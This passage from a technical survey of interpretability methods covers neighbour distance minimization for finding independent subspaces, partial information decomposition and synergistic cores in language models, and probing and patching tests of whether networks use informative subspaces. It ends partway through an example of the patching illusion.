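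Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a feature is. One of their scores is the lowest MI between a feature's two coordinates over all rotations. They grouped the directions in GPT-2's SAE dictionaries into 1,000 clusters and scored the activations each cluster reconstructs. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th, and 15th, respectively, and in each cluster the items lay in order around a circle.

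Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use circles like these. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the "Monday" token, they replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

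Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They do not know whether such features are rare or their search missed them, perhaps because most have more than two dimensions.

### Why mutually exclusive features can share a block

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) give a more general reason to expect blocks. Elhage and colleagues found that networks store more features than dimensions when each feature is rare. Huang and Hahn argue that *mutual exclusiveness* may matter more than rarity. For instance, the previous token can be "the" or "a", but not both.

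The earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane shows why this helps. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values. If the first two are active together, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at only half its strength. Features that never occur together can therefore share a few dimensions with little interference, but features that often occur together need directions at right angles.

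Suppose features come in independent groups, such as all possible previous tokens or all possible positions in the text, and at most one feature per group is active at a time. An efficient network would give each group its own subspace, at right angles to the others, with overlapping directions for the features within a group. Each subspace would then act like a variable in a program, with the group's features as its possible values.

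Huang and Hahn compare such a group to one of the irreducible features that Engels and colleagues define, but a group of mutually exclusive features, such as the dog breeds, is reducible under that definition. The case for blocks does not depend on the comparison, since a variable with many exclusive values can still be a useful unit of analysis.

### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn's method, *neighbor distance minimization* (NDM), learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation space without stretching it. For GPT-2 Small, the best version worked as follows:

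1. Start with R as the identity matrix and cut the 768 coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
2. Take a batch of 128 activations, multiply each activation a by R, and cut the result y = Ra into blocks.
3. Within each block, find each activation's nearest neighbour among about 410,000 others. An activation may have a different neighbour in every block.
4. Adjust R to shorten these distances while keeping it orthogonal.
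5. After 20,000 steps, and every 8,000 steps from then on, estimate the MI between every pair of blocks with the KSG estimator and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
6. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold of 0.04, up to one pair for every eight blocks, and continue training. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is

loss = Σₛ (1/N) Σₙ rₙ⁽ˢ⁾

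where rₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour within block s, and N is the number of activations.

To see why short distances might identify the right blocks, suppose one group records the previous token, with ten possible values, and another records the position, also with ten. If each group has its own block, the activations in a block gather around ten points, and every activation has close neighbours. If a block mixes the two groups, the same number of activations spreads over up to 100 points, so neighbours are farther apart.

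### From short distances to low total correlation

Information theory offers a second justification, which does not require the features to form exclusive groups. As in ICA, a rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so lowering the sum of the block entropies lowers the total correlation between the blocks by the same amount. The joint entropy stays fixed because a linear map changes differential entropy only by the logarithm of the factor by which it changes volume:

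h(Ra) = h(a) + log₂ |det R|

For an orthogonal matrix, |det R| is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

The step from block entropies to distances is not exact, because the NDM loss leaves out the logarithm of each distance and the factor for the number of dimensions, both of which appear in the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator. Huang and Hahn describe the information-theoretic interpretation as heuristic and report that adding the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments.

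The simplification does little harm within one block. Pál and colleagues proved that, for distributions of bounded extent in d dimensions, the sum of plain neighbour distances gives a consistent estimate of the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d. For a block of 32 dimensions, the order is 0.97, and Shannon entropy corresponds to order 1. A shorter average distance therefore indicates lower Rényi entropy of an order close to Shannon's.

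The difficulty comes from adding the average distances of different blocks. Suppose two blocks of 32 dimensions have average neighbour distances of 10 and 1, and a rotation changes these to 9 and 1.5, scaling all the distances within a block equally. The loss falls from 11 to 10.5. But the entropy of the first block falls by 32 × log₂(10/9) = 4.9 bits while that of the second rises by 32 × log₂ 1.5 = 18.7 bits, so the total correlation rises by almost 14 bits. The loss gives too much weight to blocks with large distances and, once merging has made the blocks unequal in size, too little to blocks with many dimensions.

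Direct measurement is therefore more convincing than the derivation. In GPT-2 Small, the estimated MI between blocks was much lower after training than between unrotated blocks of the same sizes. These estimates use KSG in 32 or more dimensions, where it can greatly underestimate MI, so the comparison is more reliable than the values themselves.

The blocks are also independent only up to the threshold. If the estimates are in nats, as is usual for KSG, two blocks of 32 dimensions can share up to 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) without merging, which is enough for both to encode the answers to the same three yes/no questions.

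### Recovering known groups in toy networks

Huang and Hahn first tested the method on small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the correct blocks are known. One network had to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. Each group had one active feature on 75% of inputs and none on the rest. After training, features from different groups had directions at right angles, while those within a group overlapped, as expected from the argument about exclusiveness.

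NDM received only the 12-dimensional activations. It started with six blocks of two dimensions and finished with two blocks of six, each of which depended almost entirely on one group.

Larger networks gave less exact results. With 160 features in two equal groups and 32 dimensions, the blocks had 18 and 14 dimensions. With 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, NDM returned five blocks, one of which had only two dimensions. Huang and Hahn attribute these errors mostly to local minima, in which a block mixes two groups but no small rotation shortens the distances. Randomly remixing two poor blocks every 3,000 steps helped in the small networks, helped less in the larger ones, and did not help in language models.

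The toy networks did not always form separate blocks. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups rarely occurred together, and their directions began to overlap. When four groups had to fit into ten dimensions, the two groups with the most features shared space. A language model has far more to store, so its groups may not be perfectly orthogonal.

### Tests on GPT-2 Small

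Nobody knows the correct blocks for a language model, but other researchers have traced how GPT-2 Small performs a few tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn knew from this work at which layer and token the model holds certain information, and they designed five tests. Two tests cover the position of the repeated name, each at a different layer, and the other three cover the previous token, the repeated name itself, and the last two digits of the starting year.

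In each test, they patched one block at a time with its value from a sentence in which that piece of information was different, and averaged the change in the model's output over 1,000 examples. If one block holds the information, patching that block should have a large effect and patching the others should have almost none. (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that subspace patching can mislead, but Huang and Hahn argue that the risk is lower for blocks chosen for their independence rather than their effect.)

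They measured how concentrated the effects were with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the effect of patching block i, and S is the number of blocks. G is 0 if all blocks have the same effect. If only one of 12 blocks has an effect, G is 11/12, or about 0.92. After looking at examples, Huang and Hahn judged values above 0.6 satisfactory.

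A very large block could have most of the effect just because it contains most of the activation. Huang and Hahn therefore also calculated G after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. The table averages each version of G over the five tests.

| Blocks | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
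|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clustered SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The SAE blocks come from a version of the clustering method that Engels and colleagues used. The PCA figures come from the better of two ways to divide the PCA directions into blocks. Blocks made from the original coordinates did no better than random ones.

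NDM is clearly ahead overall, but its lead over SAE clusters comes from the adjusted measures. On the unadjusted effect, the two are almost equal, and SAE clusters scored higher on two of the five tests. They scored 0.74 against NDM's 0.50 for the repeated name, and 0.73 against 0.63 for its position at the later layer, where they also led per unit of variance (0.54 against 0.38). SAE clusters can therefore concentrate a piece of information just as well as NDM, but they tend to do it in larger blocks.

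In NDM's best results, patching one block had a much larger effect than patching any other. In the year test, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while none of the other 12 blocks lowered it by more than 5.4. In the previous-token test, patching one block reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference between two token scores, by 3.60. The next most important block reduced it by 0.03.

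The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and chose the one that scored best on these same tests. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and averaged 0.63. This selection does not explain NDM's lead over SAE clusters, because the clusters' 0.56 was also the best of several configurations, and 22 of the 24 NDM runs beat it. But a researcher applying NDM to a model with no known circuits would not have such tests to choose the settings.

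The score also depends on the choice of text. The main runs used activations from MiniPile, a small text collection. With OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the score at the best settings fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile helps because it is more diverse. If so, the blocks partly reflect which properties vary independently in the sample.

### What the blocks respond to

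To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took the activation at one token and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within that block. They then read the matching texts for what they had in common. For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, the matches in one block were other instances of "a". In a second block, the matches came after "under", as this "a" did. In a third, they were at about the same position in their texts, and in a fourth, they came from passages about licences and permissions.

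NDM found 11 blocks at this layer, the fifth. Five of them, which together had 512 of the 768 dimensions, mostly recorded the last few tokens. Four smaller ones recorded the previous token, the position, the topic, and whether the current token had appeared before. The other two were unclear, as were four of the 13 blocks at the tenth layer.

The five blocks that encoded recent tokens do not seem fully independent, although they differed in detail. One encoded that a token was a first name, along with a little more context, while another encoded the exact name. Knowing the exact name is enough to tell that the token is a first name, so these two blocks must share some information.

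In one of the unclear blocks, almost all activations pointed in the same direction. Their length was usually between 10 and 50, but about 2,000 at the token that marks the end of a text. This resembles the massive activations described earlier. Huang and Hahn found a similar block at the ninth layer. It had the largest effect of any block in that layer's test of the repeated name's position, so a block can have a large effect even if nobody can say what it represents.

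### Remembered facts and facts in the prompt

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. No detailed circuits were available for these models, so Huang and Hahn used prompts that conflict with what the models learned in training. A typical prompt contains the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the incomplete sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can complete it by copying "Literature" from the prompt or by recalling "Physics" from its training.

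They patched each block with activations from two altered prompts. One replaced both mentions of Planck with a made-up name, so the model could not retrieve any facts about the person but could still copy the answer. The other replaced only the first mention, so the model could still retrieve Planck's field, but the prompt no longer gave a prize for Planck.

Without patching, Qwen copied the answer about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional block from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%. Patching the same block from the second prompt did not change how often the model gave the remembered answer. A 64-dimensional block had the opposite pattern, affecting only the copied answer. Gemma also had blocks with a strong effect for one altered prompt and almost none for the other. With PCA, random or unrotated blocks, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

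The experiment covered 552 names for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, so a few unusual names do not explain the result. It is less clear what the blocks contain. A block could affect copying because it holds the copied fact, or because it records that a name has appeared twice. Huang and Hahn therefore say only that the blocks play a role in routing the two types of knowledge. They also tried several settings for each model and kept the best one.

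### Constraints built into the method

NDM merges blocks but never splits them, so no block can be smaller than the starting size, which was 32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma. The circle of weekdays needs only two dimensions, so it would share its block with at least 30 other dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect models to store variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, in very small subspaces, which these experiments could not isolate.

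NDM also requires the blocks to be at right angles in the original space. If a network stores two independent variables along directions 60 degrees apart, the coordinate along the first direction includes half of the second variable, and NDM cannot separate the two completely with a rotation. ICA is more flexible because it whitens the activations first, which can make directions at other angles perpendicular.

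Some of what a network computes may not belong to a single block. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) used task objectives, rather than independence, to find separate subspaces for motion and colour in a vision network. Removing the motion subspace left the scores on the two tasks at 0.51 and 0.84. Removing everything outside the two subspaces left both scores at about 0.72, so both tasks also relied on the remainder. The paper suggests that the remainder may contain computations that the tasks share, or redundant copies of task information.

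Computing time is a smaller obstacle. One layer of GPT-2 Small took about two hours on a single H100 GPU, and one layer of Qwen or Gemma took about eight. Larger neighbour searches and longer training generally improved the results on GPT-2, so the method can probably find better blocks than the published ones.

### Other ways to divide the space

Huang and Hahn also tried repeatedly splitting the whole space. At each stage, they trained a separate rotation for each of several possible cuts, such as a quarter and three quarters, and kept the one with the lowest MI between the two parts. They repeated this inside each part until no cut had low enough MI. The result is a tree, so a researcher can choose between coarse and fine blocks. But training takes longer, and the preliminary results were no better. In the year test, the effect was concentrated in one block of 162 dimensions, compared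 with 64 for the merging method.

Another approach was to minimise MI directly, by adjusting the rotation to lower MINE's estimate while training MINE's critic to raise it. This did not significantly reduce the MI as measured by KSG. Training networks to predict one block from the other, while adjusting the rotation to make their predictions worse, worked better, but the final MI was still much higher than with repeated splitting. Huang and Hahn think the cause may be the difficulty of optimising two opposing objectives, rather than the objectives themselves.

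NDM uses the same blocks for every input, but some later work does not. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divides each activation into four orthogonal parts, which are not meant to be independent. The first part lies along the direction of the token the model is about to predict, so it changes from prompt to prompt.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions instead of blocks. Their method fits up to 32,000 Gaussian distributions, each with its own centre μₖ and its own subspace of ten dimensions, spanned by the columns of Wₖ:

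a ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

An activation's description therefore consists of its region and its position z within that region. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covered film genres, and its local directions distinguished fantasy from detective stories. Broader themes such as emotions spanned several neighbouring regions.

Regions can follow curved structures that a single set of flat blocks cannot, but they represent independent variables less efficiently. Three independent variables with ten values each need 30 clusters if each variable has its own block. If each region has to specify all three values, there are up to 1,000 combinations, although the local directions can capture some of the variation.

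Shafran and colleagues tested whether their regions and directions control particular properties, such as the continent of a city. They used labels to select the relevant components, then intervened on them. On Gemma-2-2B, these interventions reached 85.7% accuracy on the continent test, compared with 71.7% for SAE features and 70.0% for PCA. DAS, which uses labels to learn the subspace itself, reached 84.2%. On a multiple-choice task, where the target was the model's internal pointer to the position of the right answer, the regions reached 80.2% and DAS reached 92.0%. The comparison did not include NDM.

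When Shafran and colleagues used only the region centres, the continent result stayed at 86%, but the multiple-choice result fell from 80% to 39%. The continent depended mainly on which region an activation was in, while the multiple-choice pointer depended on the activation's position within the region.

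## Information that is shared between parts or held only jointly

Splitting an activation into independent parts does not guarantee that each piece of information ends up in a single part. Suppose two dimensions each take the value +1 or −1 independently and at random, and the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" exactly when their signs differ (a rule called *exclusive or*, or XOR). Together the dimensions carry 1 bit about the answer, but either one alone carries 0 bits, because "yes" is equally likely whatever its sign. Because the two dimensions are independent, nothing would lead NDM to put them in the same block, and if they were in different blocks, a researcher who tested each block separately would not find the answer in any of them.

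Duplicated information causes the opposite error. If both dimensions hold +1 for yes and −1 for no, each carries 1 bit, but together they still carry only 1 bit.

| Example | First dimension | Second dimension | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Ranking dimensions by their individual MI would put both XOR dimensions at the bottom and both copies at the top, although the second copy adds no information to the first. Greedy selection would skip the second copy, but it can miss information that dimensions hold only jointly.

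### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these cases, *partial information decomposition* (PID). For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, it divides the information into four amounts:

- *Redundant* information (R) is available from either source alone.
- *Unique* information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of the sources.
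- *Synergistic* information (S) is available only from both sources together.

They are related to mutual information as follows:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The XOR example has 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, and the copies have 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else. In general, though, there are three equations and four unknowns. Mutual information determines only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

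S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

A difference of zero could mean that there is no synergy or redundancy, or that there are equal amounts of both. For example, let A, B and C be independent fair coin tosses, and compare two networks:

- In the first network, one part stores A and the other stores B. The label is the pair (A, B).
- In the second, one part stores A and C, and the other stores B and C. The label consists of C and whether A and B differ.

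In both networks, each part carries 1 bit about the label and the two together carry 2 bits. Intuitively, the first network has two unique bits, while the second has one redundant bit (C) and one synergistic bit. The three MI values are the same for both networks, so they cannot distinguish them.

### Rival definitions

Defining any one of the four amounts determines the other three. A common choice is *minimum mutual information* (MMI), which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two single-source values:

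R = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

For both networks above, MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. This fits the second network, but in the first it implies that two unrelated coin tosses share 1 bit. Williams and Beer's measure takes the smaller contribution for each value of the label and then averages, and it gives the same odd result. Liardi, Down and colleagues explain in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) that critics objected that this measure compares amounts of information without checking whether the information is the same.

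Another definition does separate the two networks, giving no redundancy for the first and 1 bit for the second. It keeps the relationship between each source and the label fixed, finds the joint distribution with the least total information, and counts any information above that minimum as synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this definition, which works only for two sources.

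Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Some reasonable requirements also contradict each other. Two such requirements are that independent sources have no redundancy when the label only records their values, and that none of the amounts is negative. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that Williams and Beer's scheme cannot in general satisfy both the second requirement and a slightly stronger version of the first.

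The standard counterexample has three parts, which store bit A, bit B and whether A and B differ. The label records all three. Any two parts are independent, so they share no information. But any two parts together determine the third, so the bit in each part is redundant between that part and the other two taken together. This gives three redundant bits, but the label has only 2 bits of entropy, so the remaining amounts must add up to −1 bit.

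Another obstacle is the number of amounts a full decomposition has to compute. With three sources, for example, information can be shared between one source and a pair, or between two overlapping pairs. The number of amounts rises from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention modules). Riedl and Rosas list options that need less computation, such as decomposing only small groups, or computing a summary that gives the balance between synergy and redundancy but not the amount of each.

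### Information relays in a small network

An earlier method avoids the full decomposition by measuring only what a group of neurons adds to all the others. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) studies a handwritten-digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons. It defines a group's *relay information* as the information shared by the digit, the network's output and the group, given the state of the other neurons. Conditioning on the other neurons includes the group's unique and synergistic information but excludes what the others duplicate. If the output is always correct, one dimension of the XOR pair has 1 bit of relay information, and one of the two copies has 0.

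Hintze and Adami reduced each neuron to two values by clustering its activations. Twenty such neurons have over a million possible states, far too many to sample with 60,000 images. But the measured entropy of the hidden layer was about 3.3 bits, the entropy of about ten equally common states, so they judged the sample sufficient.

They then looked for the most informative group of each size. They started with all 20 neurons and repeatedly removed the one whose loss reduced the relay information least. This took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours to test every possible group. Fewer than 0.9% of groups carried more information than the ones the search found.

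The control was a second network assembled from ten small ones, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise one digit. The method correctly identified the pair of neurons for each digit. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many neurons, which did not form separate groups.

Hintze and Adami also set groups of neurons to zero and measured the damage. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, and it predicted damage better than group size did. The method is less reliable when neurons duplicate one another, because several groups may then be equally good and the search may keep any one of them.

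### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to much larger networks. They used an extension of PID, *integrated information decomposition*, in which the target is the future of the sources themselves. For each pair of heads, it measures how much the present state of the pair reveals about its next state. The information can be redundant, unique to either head or synergistic at each of the two times, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. The procedure was as follows:

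1. Give the model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every generated token, record the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector.
3. For every pair of heads, estimate the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times.
4. Average each of these over all pairs that include a given head.
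5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, the researchers analysed experts instead of heads and found the same pattern. They call the middle region a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

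In theory, removing synergistic parts should do more damage than removing redundant ones. If two parts are copies, the network can lose one without losing information, but losing either half of an XOR pair destroys all the information the pair holds jointly. In all four models Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested, disabling heads or experts in order of synergy changed next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. To compare synergistic and redundant heads directly, they added noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random set. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell most when the noise was added to the synergistic heads and least when it was added to the redundant ones.

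They also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave MATH accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half, and about 5.0 higher than training the redundant half. The standard deviations are across training runs, with five runs per condition, so they indicate a consistent difference but not necessarily a large one. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

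The interventions show that the ranking is related to importance, but they do not show that synergy is the reason. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random set comes from the whole network. Disabling middle-layer heads might do more damage for some other reason. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

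Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They used ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The synergistic region began earlier in some models, and synergy increased more gradually with depth when they analysed MLP outputs alone. In Gemma3-12B-IT, disabling synergistic heads reduced accuracy most and disabling redundant heads reduced it least. The study supports the original result but uses almost the same measure, so it has most of the same weaknesses.

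To test what the middle layers represent, Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on different words, as in "oil pig pig oil". The probes did best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream. This is more direct evidence than the synergy scores that those layers represent abstract patterns, because the scores concern only how heads' current values predict their future values.

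### Synergy as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use information decomposition whenever they claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Rosas also co-wrote the synergistic-core study. They point out that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different effects, which makes the claims hard to compare or refute. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The same criterion could apply to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

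Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are useful, but argue that many of them mix redundancy with synergy, so researchers need PID at least to interpret them. They also use PID to make predictions. For example, they expect a network to shift from redundancy to synergy during grokking, when it suddenly stops memorising and starts to generalise. Researchers cannot test this with the effective-feature count that Bereska and colleagues tracked during grokking, because it does not separate redundancy from synergy.

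The argument for distinguishing redundancy from synergy is convincing, because the XOR and copy examples show that scoring each part alone can be very misleading. It is less clear whether current measures can distinguish them in a language model. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use, and they recommend checking whether results hold under different choices.

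### Weaknesses of the current scores

The choice of redundancy measure could affect the synergistic core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula in their methods, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI. Zhang and colleagues also used MMI, which can indicate synergy between unrelated heads.

Suppose two heads are completely independent, and each head's value at one token carries 0.5 bits about its own value at the next. The pair's present state then carries 1 bit about its next state, without any interaction. MMI treats the smaller contribution, 0.5 bits, as redundant, and must add an equal amount of synergy to keep the total correct. Applying this to both the present and the future, with the formulas that Zhang and colleagues give, yields 1 bit of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. (Some of the other 14 terms are negative, which brings the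 total back to 1 bit.)

A head could therefore rank as synergistic because its output length is predictable from one token to the next and unrelated to that of other heads. Middle-layer heads may combine information, but this ranking alone does not show it. A useful control would pair a head's values on one prompt with another head's values on a different prompt. Any synergy that remained could not come from interaction between the heads. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of AI agents that controlled for this kind of self-predictability.

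The Gaussian estimator that Zhang and colleagues used can also miss real synergy, because it detects only linear relationships. In the XOR example, neither dimension is correlated with the answer, so a Gaussian estimator would give 0 bits for the pair as well.

Some studies use "synergy" for a different quantity. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, replace the image, the text or both with noise and measure how much the direction of a head's output changes. They classify heads mainly by the balance between the effects of image and text, and note that their synergy score is not a true measure of synergy. Their "synergy heads" are therefore not comparable with those of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues.

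Scores for pairs also reveal little about larger groups. Suppose three independent dimensions are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Any one or two of them carry 0 bits about the label, but all three together carry 1 bit. A model with hundreds of heads could have many such combinations, and averaging over pairs would not reveal them. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scored groups of three heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. It found redundancy, which agrees with the pattern for early layers in the core study. But its score compares the information in a triple with the sum over its pairs, so it measures only the balance between synergy and redundancy, and redundancy could hide a smaller amount of synergy.

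Reducing each head to the length of its output may discard the most information. If a head writes one vector for French text and another of the same length for Spanish, its recorded value is the same for both, even though its output identifies the language. Two heads could also each store one bit of an XOR pair in the direction of their output, and the analysis would miss it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest measures that account for the direction of a head's output.

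## Testing whether the network uses an informative subspace

High MI between a subspace and a label does not show that the network uses the subspace. In the earlier true/false classifier, the spare copy carried the full bit, but no later layer used it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a network that adds three numbers. A probe can read two of its hidden units perfectly, but neither affects the output.

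A probe may also succeed by reading something other than the property. Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may only be detecting how common a word is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the activation.

### Removing a subspace

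If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used iterative nullspace projection to delete directions from BERT's activations until a linear classifier for the property could barely beat guessing the most common label. They then passed what was left to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

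Deleting directions can reduce accuracy whatever they represent, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the true labels for the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property can explain the drop.

Before any deletion, accuracy was about 94%. It was this high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

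| Property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
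| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the clearest contrast, probes could read both part of speech (with 12 types) and phrase boundaries, but only deleting part of speech did much harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.09 with importance, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well. The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the activation. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase-end directions did slightly more harm than deleting random ones (56.2% accuracy against 57.3%). Earlier layers may also use phrase boundaries.

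The random control has the same weakness as the one in the LEACE experiments: it matches the number of directions but not their variance. Two random directions out of 768 hold on average only 0.26% of the variance, compared with 90% for the top two in GPT-2. A fairer control would match both the number of directions and their variance. One way to build it is to take random combinations of the PCA directions and keep those with about the same variance as the tested subspace.

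The deletion method also matters. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that in two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than iterative nullspace projection. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes the directions between class means. Both also allowed better recovery when the model received the true labels.

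### Patching a subspace

Deletion shows whether a property matters at all. Subspace patching is more specific, because it tests whether changing the property's value changes the answer accordingly. The researcher runs the network on a base input, with activation a, and a source input, with activation s, that differ in the property. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the patched activation is

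a + UUᵀ(s − a)

The network then continues from this activation. The researcher measures how often the answer changes to the one that fits the source's value, or how much the difference between the two answers' scores changes.

A random subspace is again a useful control, here matched to the tested subspace on the variance of the difference s − a. Patching from a source with the same value of the property should not change the answer. Patching the whole activation shows how much effect there is to explain at that point in the network.

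### Learning the subspace from its effect

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses patching to find the subspace as well as to test it. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesis predicts the answer that the network should give if that variable took its value from the source. DAS then adjusts U by gradient descent, with the network's own weights fixed, to minimise

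loss = −average of log p(predicted answer | patched activation)

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to patch.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect scores for two networks, one that judged whether pairs of objects were equal and one that judged whether one word entailed another. The representation of entailment could be divided into parts that recorded the identities of the words, so even a perfect score does not prove that the subspace holds the proposed variable and nothing simpler.

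A random subspace is too weak a control for distributed alignment search (DAS), because DAS optimises its subspace to have a large effect. A stronger control runs the same search on a network that could not have learned the variable, for example after randomising the relevant weights.

### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can change a network's output through a subspace that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first holds a yes/no feature as +1 or −1, and no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the output equals this second coordinate. The table shows the results of patching the activation (−1, 0) with values from (1, 0).

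| Part patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
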